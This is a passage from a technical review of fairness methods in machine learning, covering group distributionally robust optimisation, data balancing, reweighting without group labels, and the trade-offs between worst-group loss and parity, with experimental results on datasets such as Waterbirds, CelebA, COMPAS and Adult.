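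Minimising the worst-group loss does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. Model 2 minimises that loss, yet its true positive rates can differ by 40 points between the groups, as the earlier breakdown of its errors shows. A developer can't simply use the false positive rate as the loss, because a classifier that refuses everyone has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues therefore cap each group's false positive rate and minimise overall error under the cap. They tested this on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, that researchers use to predict reoffending. The most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in the worst group. A cap of 5% gave an overall error rate of 39%, and a cap of zero raised it to 44%.

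Another option is to define groups by outcome as well as by attribute, so that people in group B who would repay and people in group B who would default are separate groups. Limiting the highest error rate then also limits the differences in error rates between A and B. If none of these groups has an error rate above 12%, neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate can differ between A and B by more than 12 percentage points.

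### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues used cells of this kind in experiments with three datasets. In Waterbirds, which they assembled from existing photographs, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction in this dataset, so the smallest group is pairs that contain such a word but whose first sentence implies the second.

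With standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. All the group losses were then close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. The networks still performed badly on new data from the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues then increased regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Their two measures were a penalty on large parameters, set 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than the default, and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives the worst group's accuracy on new data, in per cent.

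| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation made group DRO much more accurate on the worst group and, except on MultiNLI, made ERM less accurate on it. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI. A network that cannot fit every example has to lose accuracy somewhere, and ERM loses it on groups with few examples. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, against 97.5% for group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO's overall accuracy was one to three points lower than ERM's.

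Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that the problem extends to every method that only reweights training examples. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step changes θ by

−η Σ q_i x_i (prediction_i − y_i)

where x_i is example i's list of features and y_i its outcome. Whatever the weights q_i are, the change is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If the model has more parameters than there are examples, and no example's features are a combination of the others', then only one parameter setting that training can reach in this way fits all the examples. The weights alter the path to that setting but not the setting itself. Zhai and colleagues trained a model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting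 and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

Zhai and colleagues extended the proof to very wide neural networks trained in small steps, provided the weights settle at positive values. They also showed that regularisation can help only if it noticeably lowers performance on the training data, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues saw. They concluded that progress requires methods that do more than reweight, or new loss functions. The margin-based loss of Deng and colleagues is one attempt at a new loss function.

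### Balancing the data instead

If weights matter so little, simpler methods might do as well. Sagawa and colleagues had compared group DRO with a network trained on examples sampled equally often from each group. Group DRO led by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but by 12.9 on MultiNLI, where equal sampling did worse than ERM.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 50 random combinations of training settings per method and dataset. They added CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a race. One of their methods discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data, in per cent.

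| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding down to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On Waterbirds, discarding examples leaves only 224 of 4,795 images, yet the result matched group DRO's within the margin of error and was about seven times faster. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 47.8% in their most thoroughly tuned comparison, so part of group DRO's original lead probably came from a weakly tuned baseline.

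Idrissi and colleagues used group labels for tuning, since they chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A developer who can label only a few thousand people should therefore probably reserve many of them for validation.

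Discarding data also avoids the result of Zhai and colleagues, because the network no longer has to fit the discarded examples. Idrissi and colleagues found that performance stayed stable over long training when data was discarded, while equal sampling worked in their illustrative example only with careful early stopping. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data helps one type of classifier, the support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If features often take extreme values, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one and can pull the boundary towards a misleading feature. Cutting the groups to equal size reduces this pull.

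These experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and they do not settle which method is best now. More recent methods mostly change what the learner minimises. They address poorly estimated group losses and the choice between models that perform equally well on the worst-off group.

### Group losses estimated from few people

A small group's training loss is an unreliable estimate of its test loss. In the Waterbirds experiment with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. The opponent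 then keeps weight on the small group even after its training loss has fallen below the others'. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces this correction with a second layer of DRO. The method surrounds each group's data with a ball of distributions and uses the highest loss in the ball as the group's loss. The ball's radius is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance people's data must move to turn one distribution into another. In each round the algorithm shifts every example slightly in the direction that raises its loss, updates the group weights and then updates the model. This also covers changes within a group over time, which ordinary group DRO ignores. Konti and colleagues report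 advantages over ERM, single-ball DRO and group DRO on real data. For neural networks, however, they replace the separate radii with one penalty on shifting examples for all groups, so a small group does not automatically receive a wider margin as it does with C/√n_g.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) show that group DRO is a special case of a more general problem in which the available data and the decision concern different kinds of objects.

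### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a developer replaces model 1 with a model that errs on 40% of each group. Error rates are now equal, but group B is no better off and another 270 people in group A receive a wrong prediction. Critics of parity call this levelling down. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home, where nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged, so extra errors for one group would mostly harm disadvantaged people rather than privileged ones.

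Minimising the worst-group loss never requires such a change. Let m be the lowest achievable worst-group loss. If a model has the same loss in every group, that shared loss is also its worst-group loss, so it is at least m. The minimax model attains m, so none of its group losses is above m. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model as under any equal-loss model from the same class. Martinez and colleagues add that a policymaker who insists on equality can start from the minimax model and deliberately add errors for the better-off groups.

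Diana and colleagues found the effect in the COMPAS data. With constraints for race and sex together, the minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. The algorithm for equal error rates produced rates of 38% to 39%, which is worse for every group. These results are on the training data, and they also reflect the limits of linear classifiers, since someone who knew each person's group could have equalised the rates at 32.5% by adding random errors.

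Martinez and colleagues tested the approach on records of intensive-care patients, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. ERM predicted survival correctly for 89.5% of patients overall but for only 19.0% of the worst group. The minimax model raised accuracy for the worst group to 72.6% and lowered overall accuracy to 76.2%. Applying the threshold correction of Hardt and colleagues to equalise accuracy narrowed the largest gap between groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but it lowered overall accuracy by another 3.8 points and did not improve accuracy for the worst group.

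The benefit is often much smaller. On a standard income dataset, where predictions were less accurate for men than for women, minimax logistic regression raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0%, about as much as results varied between random splits of the data. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, reports that when ERM already minimises the worst-group loss, minimax methods return solutions indistinguishable from ERM's.

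### The case against minimising only the worst loss

Critics of minimax training point out that its objective does not measure gaps between groups. If group B's error rate is stuck at 20%, the objective has the same value whether group A's is 19% or 1%. Someone who objects to levelling down will prefer 1%. But a lower error rate for group A can harm group B, because people often compete for the same things. If better predictions bring more loans to creditworthy members of group A, they can outbid members of group B for houses, even though group B's error rate has not changed.

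A group whose outcomes are hard to predict can also dominate training. An example that Mohri and colleagues use to argue for their method also shows this problem. In it, the features do not distinguish between two equally large groups. Outcomes in group 1 are always positive, and outcomes in group 2 are as random as coin tosses. ERM predicts a 75% chance of a positive outcome for everyone, whereas the minimax model predicts 50%. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, switching from ERM to the minimax model lowers group 2's loss from 0.84 to 0.69 but raises group 1's from 0.29 to 0.69, so predictions for group 1 become no better than chance.

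Martinez and colleagues show where the conflict comes from. For common losses, a group's loss is the sum of irreducible noise and a term for how far the predictions are from the best ones for that group. Training can reduce only the second term, so a group with a lot of noise remains the worst off however the model is trained. The conflict disappears if the features reveal each person's group and the model is flexible enough to give every group its own best predictions.

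As a compromise, Diana and colleagues propose minimising overall error while keeping every group's error rate below a limit γ. In the running example, a limit of 30% permits an equal mixture of models 1 and 2, which has an overall error rate of 14.25%, compared with 15.5% for model 2 alone. However, the proven bound on computation is much larger, rising from 35 rounds to about 270,000 for two groups and a tolerance of 0.1.

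A low loss in every group also does little good if the recorded outcomes are discriminatory. If past employers underpaid women, a model that predicts women's salaries accurately will reproduce the underpayment. Mohri and colleagues state that their method corrects bias in training but not in the data, and Martinez and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. Equalized odds has the same weakness, but demographic parity does not, because it does not use recorded outcomes.

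### Choosing between models with the same worst loss

Several models can share the lowest worst-group loss. For example, a model with error rates of 15% for group A and 20% for group B ties with a model that has 20% for both, although the first is better for group A. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other available model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Martinez and colleagues choose the minimax model from among the Pareto-efficient ones, which rules out the model with 20% for both groups. If the losses are convex and the class of models is rich enough, every Pareto-efficient model minimises some weighted sum of group losses, so the search reduces to finding the right weights.

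*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a model is minimax if all groups have the same loss and no other model lowers every group's loss at once. Because the losses are equal, any model with a lower worst-group loss would have to lower the loss of every group. But a model that meets both conditions may not exist.

For two groups, the Pareto-efficient model with the smallest gap between the groups' error rates is also the minimax model. With three groups, these can be different models. For example, one efficient model might have error rates of 10%, 25% and 30%, and another 18%, 18% and 32%. The second has a smaller gap, 14 points instead of 20, but its worst error rate is higher.

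*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) lets the developer choose the fairness metric used to select among efficient models. The method trains a model for given group weights, which keeps it efficient, and adjusts the weights to improve the metric. On three samples of US employment data, Tanji and colleagues show that the more common approach, adding a fairness penalty to the average loss, produces models that are worse than necessary for both men and women. Their method improved the chosen metric compared with minimax training and equal sampling, with no loss of accuracy on test data. They describe minimax training as always efficient, but the tie above shows that it is efficient only if it also breaks ties.

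Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, put the gap into the objective. In its simplest form for two groups, the learner minimises

π_A L_A + π_B L_B + κ π_A π_B |L_A − L_B|

where π_A and π_B are weights that sum to one and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for a gap. Because κ is at most 1, raising a group's loss can never lower the total, so the learner has no incentive to level down. The model that errs on 40% of both groups scores 0.40 whatever the weights, and model 1 never scores more than that.

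The choice of weights still determines which group benefits. If the weights π_A and π_B are the population shares, 0.9 and 0.1, then even with κ = 1 model 1 scores 0.157 and model 2 scores 0.1595, so the learner keeps model 1, which errs on 40% of group B. With equal weights, the scores are 0.325 and 0.1875, and the learner chooses model 2.

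## Distributionally robust training without group labels

Group DRO compares the average losses of known groups, so it needs a group label for everyone in the training data. A developer without labels can instead try to protect every group above a chosen size, whoever belongs to it. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) developed this approach for services such as speech recognition. These services often work badly for people with minority accents, and developers seldom know which users have those accents. The paper also covers what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on the users who remain.

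### Users who leave and groups that shrink

People whom a service often misunderstands are more likely to stop using it. The next training set then contains fewer people like them, ERM gives their group less weight, and the service gets worse for those who stay. Hashimoto and colleagues model the number of users in group k, written N_k, from one round of training to the next:

next N_k = N_k · ν(L_k) + b_k

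L_k is the group's average loss under the current model, ν(L_k) is the share of its members who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

In the running example, suppose that in each round, each group loses a share of its members equal to its error rate, while 120 people from group A and 80 from group B join. The service starts with 900 users from group A and 100 from group B. ERM chooses model 1 whenever group B makes up less than a fifth of users, so it starts with model 1. The groups then settle at 120/0.10 = 1,200 and 80/0.40 = 200 users. Group B supplies 40% of the newcomers but makes up only 14% of the users, so ERM keeps choosing model 1. Under model 2, the groups would settle at 800 and 400, and ERM would keep choosing model 2. Using model 2 for the first three rounds would raise group B's share to 22%, enough for ERM to choose model 2 from then on.

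A service that starts out fair can also become unfair as users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a model that outputs a single number. The ideal output is −1 for half the users and 1 for the other half, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. An output of 0 serves both halves equally well. But if a share exp(−loss) of each group stays each round, a small imbalance near this point grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, per round, until the model mainly serves one group. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, one extra user in either group moves the best output all the way to that group's ideal.

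### A ball that contains every large enough group

Let p be the distribution of people in the data, and let q be another distribution. For each kind of person, meaning each combination of features and outcome, the density ratio w is the probability under q divided by the probability under p. If w = 5, that kind of person is five times as common under q. The chi-square divergence measures how far q is from p:

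D(q, p) = average over p of (w − 1)²

The uncertainty set is the ball of all distributions with a divergence of at most r, and the robust risk is the highest average loss across these distributions. The developer minimises this risk without knowing which groups exist.

The robust risk is the largest average loss over the distributions in the ball, so a group's average loss cannot exceed it if the group's own distribution lies inside the ball. Let α be the group's share of the population (not the slack in a parity constraint). Each kind of person is at least α times as common in the data as in the group, so w cannot exceed 1/α, and w − 1 lies between −1 and 1/α − 1. If the group is at most half the population, (w − 1)² is therefore at most (1/α − 1)², and so is the divergence, so a ball of radius r = (1/α − 1)² contains the group's distribution. For a group with a fifth of the population,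 this radius is 16.

A much smaller radius is enough. The average of w over p is 1, because q's probabilities sum to one. Since w is at most 1/α, w² is at most w/α, so the average of w² is at most 1/α. Then

D(q, p) = (average of w²) − 1 ≤ 1/α − 1

For α = 0.2 this gives a radius of 4 instead of 16. No smaller radius is enough in general, because the divergence equals 1/α − 1 if nobody outside the group has the same features and outcome as anyone inside it. By the same formula, a ball of radius 16 contains every group that makes up at least 1/17 of the population, or 5.9%. A developer who used that radius to protect groups of 20% would also be protecting much smaller ones, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

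### Ignoring small losses and squaring large ones

Searching over every distribution in the ball would be impractical, but the robust risk has an equivalent form, its dual, that needs only the original data:

robust risk = minimum over η of [ η + √(1 + r) · √(average of (ℓ − η)₊²) ]

Here ℓ is a person's loss and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds a threshold η, or zero if it does not. For any q in the ball and any η, the average loss under q is at most η plus the average over p of w(ℓ − η)₊. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that second average is at most the root mean square of w times the root mean square of (ℓ − η)₊. The first factor is at most √(1 + r), because the average of w² is the divergence plus 1. The best choice of η closes the remaining gap. (Hashimoto and colleagues print √(1 + 2r), which suits a divergence defined with a factor of one half. With their own definition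 it gives a valid but looser bound.)

To train a model, the developer fixes η and minimises the average squared excess by ordinary gradient descent. People with losses below η have no influence, and everyone else's influence grows with their excess. If the loss is convex, a binary search finds the best η. For a neural network, the developer tunes η along with the other settings.

The bound can be exact if everyone in a group has the same loss, but it loosens when losses vary within groups. Suppose 70% of the population are in group A with a loss of 0.1, 10% are in group A with a loss of 1.5, and 20% are in group B with a loss of 0.6. Group A's average loss is 0.275, so group B is the worst-off group. But the opponent has access only to individual losses, so it puts much of its weight on the members of group A whose loss is 1.5.

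| Quantity | Value | Weight on group B | Weight on the unlucky tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst-group loss | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |
| Average loss of the worst fifth | 1.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Robust risk, radius 4 | 1.20 | 33% | 67% |
| Robust risk, radius 16 | 1.50 | 0% | 100% |

With radius 4 the threshold η is 0.3. With radius 16 the worst distribution contains nobody from group B, although the ball was meant to protect groups of that size. The average loss of the worst fifth is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of the population. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, prove that CVaR lies between the worst-group loss and the chi-square robust risk, so it bounds the worst-group loss more tightly. Hashimoto and colleagues still preferred the chi-square ball because it is easy to optimise and did better than similar balls in their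 tests.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if a group's loss stays below a certain limit, its share of users never falls below α in later rounds, so the same ball continues to protect it. The limit depends on retention and on the group's share of newcomers. In the retention example, if every group keeps less than 90% of its members in a round, an error rate of up to 20% is low enough to keep group B's share above 20% once it is there. They concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

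### A simulation and an autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with two groups. The best straight boundary for either group was no better than chance on the other, but a compromise boundary classified both well. In each round, 1,000 people joined each group, existing users left in proportion to the error rate, and the researchers refitted a logistic regression. Under ERM, chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and on most runs accuracy for that group collapsed after about 300 rounds. DRO held accuracy at about 80%. When the smaller group made up 1% of the data, DRO still classified 75% of its members correctly.

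The second test used 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English by estimated dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten simple autocomplete systems, five with ERM and five with DRO, on mixtures of the two dialects that ranged from 10% to 90% African-American English. They collected feedback from 1,000 users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each user retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using such a system.

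For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 under DRO, compared with 3.7 under ERM, and retention was 85% instead of 70%. Both measures were slightly lower under DRO for the majority dialect. The researchers interpolated between the survey answers and simulated the later rounds with the retention formula, rather than observing users leave over several rounds. They also assigned each user to represent speakers of one dialect, so some who retyped tweets in African-American English may not have spoken it.

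Satisfaction and retention were higher for the minority dialect than for the majority. User comments suggested that this was because users valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss did not measure this preference, so part of the benefit may have been a lucky side effect of giving rare words more weight.

### Who counts as worst off

Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as an application of Rawls's difference principle, with accuracy as the resource to distribute. The principle favours arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls argued that such an arrangement is stable as well as fair, because minorities have reason to consent to it and help maintain it. The retention loop illustrates this argument, since users who fare badly under ERM withdraw their consent by leaving.

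The comparison also raises old objections to Rawls, which Hashimoto and colleagues list but don't try to settle. One is that his principle is extremely averse to risk. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian who gives more weight to gains for the badly off could reach egalitarian conclusions without it. The objection most damaging to DRO is that the principle protects an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals.

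The people DRO treats as worst off share only a high loss, unlike Rawls's worst-off people, who share a social position. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of fairness with incomplete demographics, warn that in classification this "group" may consist mainly of misclassified people, so that focusing on it does little for any disadvantaged community.

### When the bound equals one

The problem is easiest to see with zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the overall error rate e is at least α. The misclassified people then form a group large enough for the ball to contain, and that group's error rate is 100%, so the robust risk is 1 whatever the error rates of the real groups. To protect group B, with a tenth of the population, the developer needs a radius of at least 9. Model 1 errs on 13% of people and model 2 on 15.5%, so both have a robust risk of 1 and DRO cannot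 distinguish between them.

More accurate models do not solve the problem. For error rates below 1/(1 + r), the robust risk is

e + √(r · e · (1 − e))

The robust risk depends only on the overall error rate. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the population. One model errs on 20% of group B and on no one else, so its overall error rate is 2%. Another errs on 3% of each group. With r = 9, their robust risks are 0.44 and 0.54, so DRO selects the first model, even though it serves group B far worse.

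Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for a broad family of balls, including the chi-square one, robust risk with zero-one loss ranks models exactly as ordinary risk does until the robust risk reaches 1. They found related problems with the smooth losses that developers use in training. For binary classification, any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that rises faster for large errors. If the model can represent any rule and data are unlimited, DRO with common losses has a solution that makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution.

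The second result does not rule out a benefit from DRO, because real models cannot represent every rule. In the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, no straight boundary could classify everyone well, and a steeper loss changed who was classified badly. They accept that the bound can be loose for classification, but note that it remains valid and is sometimes nearly exact.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to an overly flexible set of distributions, and propose limiting it with assumptions about how the population may change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes a similar criticism in the context of fairness. A ball of distributions includes changes in people's features and outcomes within each group, which are unrelated to the groups' relative sizes, and it must be large to cover every plausible mix of groups.

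### Outliers that look like a minority

A person with a wrongly recorded outcome also has a high loss, and DRO cannot distinguish them from a member of a badly served group. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist such outliers.

Zhai and colleagues found that the problem was serious on the COMPAS data, where CVaR and chi-square DRO were both less accurate than ERM, on average and in the worst of four groups. Both methods' accuracy was also unstable during training, although the training loss fell steadily, which suggests that the optimiser was working properly. The researchers then repeatedly trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 people with the highest losses, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the outcomes, ERM performed slightly worse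 and DRO performed much worse.

Their remedy, DORO, drops the highest-loss examples, a small fraction ε of each batch, and applies DRO to the rest. In their experiments, this always raised worst-group accuracy over plain DRO, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. But the dropped examples may include the people the method is meant to protect. On the CelebA photographs, the best ε was 0.5%, while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so the cut could in principle remove more than half of that group.

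The theoretical guarantee is also weak for small groups. It states that the worst-group loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO version of CVaR and (3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ is an upper bound on the root mean square loss. For a group of 10% (α = 0.1) and contamination of 1% (ε = 0.01), the second term is about 3σ. For model 1, with zero-one loss, σ is at least √0.13 = 0.36, so the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the DORO algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

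Zhai and colleagues still used group labels in their experiments, choosing the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. They tried several ways of choosing a model without labels and found none satisfactory. The best α on CelebA was also far larger than the true size of the smallest group, so a developer who followed the theory would have picked a poor value.

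In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) handle noisy outcomes differently, by learning during training how much weight to give easy, moderate and hard examples. They judge an example's difficulty by comparing the model's score for the recorded outcome with its highest score for any outcome. They report smaller disparities on the Adult data, a standard set of US income records, but the method does not guarantee a low loss for any group.

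Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers, such as those for loans, criminality and admissions. The minorities implied by DRO may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered historical bias, and the method cannot enforce fairness towards a particular group. It is therefore unsuitable for US car-loan and credit-card lenders who are not allowed to ask about race, although they are among the developers who most need a method that works without labels.

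### An opponent that needs a pattern

One way to handle outliers is to limit whose weights the opponent can raise. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) lets the opponent raise weights only in regions that it can identify from people's features and outcomes. Scattered recording errors follow no simple rule, so a limited opponent should miss them. A badly served group may be easier to find, because features such as postcode are correlated with race.

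The opponent is a second model, which gives person i a score f_i between 0 and 1. The method converts the scores into weights:

weight_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ f_j

where n is the number of people. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 1, and the average weight is 2. The learner and the opponent take turns, the learner lowering the weighted loss and the opponent raising it. A more complex opponent can find smaller regions but may also start picking out individual outliers. In the experiments a linear opponent worked best.

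Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. Compared with ERM, their method raised the worst group's AUC from 0.867 to 0.881 on the Adult data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school records, but lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. DRO did worse than their method on all three datasets, even when they tuned DRO for overall AUC.

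To explain the COMPAS result, they tested how well a linear model could infer race from features and outcomes. It was correct for 61% of people in COMPAS, 90% in Adult and 94% in the law school data. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because about 86% of people in Adult are white and always guessing "white" would score nearly as well there. The opponent also gave high weights to everyone in Adult with a high income, including people whom the learner already classified correctly, which suggests that the gains on Adult came partly from correcting for the rarity of high incomes.

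The protection against outliers is also limited. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped outcomes at random in the Adult data and set α = 0.2 for DRO, their method and DRO performed about equally well until more than 20% of outcomes were wrong. Beyond that, DRO fell far behind. They also state that their method offers no guarantee for a group if features and outcomes carry no information about it.

### How small a group can be

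Adversarially reweighted learning sets no minimum size for the regions the opponent may choose. In *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) set an explicit minimum and prove that it cannot be arbitrarily small.

Take 100 loan applicants with identical features, of whom 85 will repay and 15 will default. The opponent can form a hidden group from the 15 who will default and 15 of those who will repay. Within that group the outcome is a coin toss, and the features cannot reveal who belongs to it. If the opponent does this for every combination of features, the hidden group makes up 30% of the population, and the best prediction for it is 50% for everybody. A smaller hidden group can have the same balance. For two outcomes, the critical size is therefore

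2 × (average probability of the less likely outcome, given the features)

The quantity in brackets is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. If that were 13% in the running example, the critical size would be 26%. A method that covered group B by protecting every possible group of 10% would have to predict a 50% chance of repayment for every applicant. The result holds for log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability.

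Letting the opponent use only features avoids this collapse but may not improve on ERM. Martinez and colleagues note that if groups depend only on features, and the model can treat each combination of features separately, the best prediction for each combination is the same whatever the group weights, so ERM would already find it. Protection without labels therefore helps mainly when the model is too simple to predict well for everyone, or when groups differ in outcomes and are large.

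Blind Pareto Fairness is their algorithm for groups above a minimum size. The opponent gives each person a weight between a small positive number and 1, with the average weight equal to the minimum group size. The lower limit keeps everyone's loss in the calculation, so the learner has a reason to improve predictions for people who are already well served, whom DRO ignores. Without that limit, all the weight would go to the people with the highest losses, as in CVaR. On four datasets, the algorithm matched DRO for the worst-off people and generally did better for the rest. The convergence proof covers a random mixture of the models from all rounds, but in practice the researchers keep only the last model.

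The experiments also confirmed the limit on group size. On the Adult data, where the critical size is about 30%, a minimum group size of 15% gave an accuracy of 62.3% for white people and 67.5% for Black people. Raising the minimum to 40% increased these figures to 80.2% and 88.0%. So trying to protect smaller groups made predictions much worse for a real minority. Adversarially reweighted learning also drifted towards predicting 50% for everyone in most cases when Martinez and colleagues gave its opponent a large network.

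The composition of the worst-off group supports the warning from Hashimoto and colleagues. The algorithm mostly protected people whose incomes were hard to predict. With a minimum group size of 15%, Black people made up 5.6% of the group it treated as worst off, compared with 9.6% of the data. High earners made up 51% of the group, compared with 24% of the data.

### Does a better worst case narrow the gaps?

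Even a method that helps the people it is meant to help can achieve a low worst-group loss without a small gap between groups, or the reverse. Lahoti and colleagues compared their method with one that penalises differences in false positive rates. The penalty narrowed those differences, but on Adult and COMPAS it left the worst group with a lower AUC. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether improving the worst case also improves parity. Some experiments found that it did not, while others found that it helped with measures such as equalized odds.

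A hiring experiment with known groups in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) suggests why. It compared two ways of applying Rawls's principle to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Building the principle into training raised accuracy for the worst group from 61.8% to 65.4%, the best result of any method, but raised the hiring rate of the worst-off by only 3.1%. Adjusting a finished forest raised worst-group accuracy less, to 63.9%, but raised that hiring rate by 48.7% and slightly reversed the gap between groups. Accuracy counts correct rejections as well as correct hires, so it can improve even when the employer hires few additional people from the group.

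Helping the worst-off group and equalising outcomes fit together better when a decision-maker can move a benefit from one group to another. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, maximising the benefit to the worst-off group then equalises true positives relative to group size. If one group had more, moving some of the resource to the worst-off group would improve the minimum. This matches equality of opportunity only if the same share of each group is truly positive. On COMPAS, *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) found that giving the minority group more weight raised worst-group accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gap.

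Other measures give less favourable results. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measures the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that each group receives. In income data from North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for predicting those of white workers. Group DRO gave the two groups clearly unequal shares of their possible improvement, and a method that minimises the largest regret left white workers worse off than under the baseline.

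The choice of measure also affects how large the conflict appears. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a correction for equalized odds that lowered accuracy in the worst intersectional group by 13.3 percentage points. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by only 3.2 points, so most of the apparent harm came from a change in how readily the classifier made positive predictions. Researchers could measure all these effects only because their test data contained group labels. A developer without such labels will find it hard to tell whether the training helped, as Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge.

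## Noisy group labels and the distributionally robust constraint

Treating noisy group labels as true can give the wrong error rate for a group, as the earlier example of swapped labels showed. A classifier trained this way may also satisfy the fairness constraints on the recorded groups but violate them on the true ones. The size of the violation depends on how many labels are wrong and whose they are.

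### Treating noisy labels as true

Suppose a lender infers that each applicant belongs to the majority group in their neighbourhood. There are four neighbourhoods, each with 100 applicants.

| Neighbourhood | True members of A | True members of B | Recorded group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | B | Refuse |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | B | Approve |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | A | Refuse |
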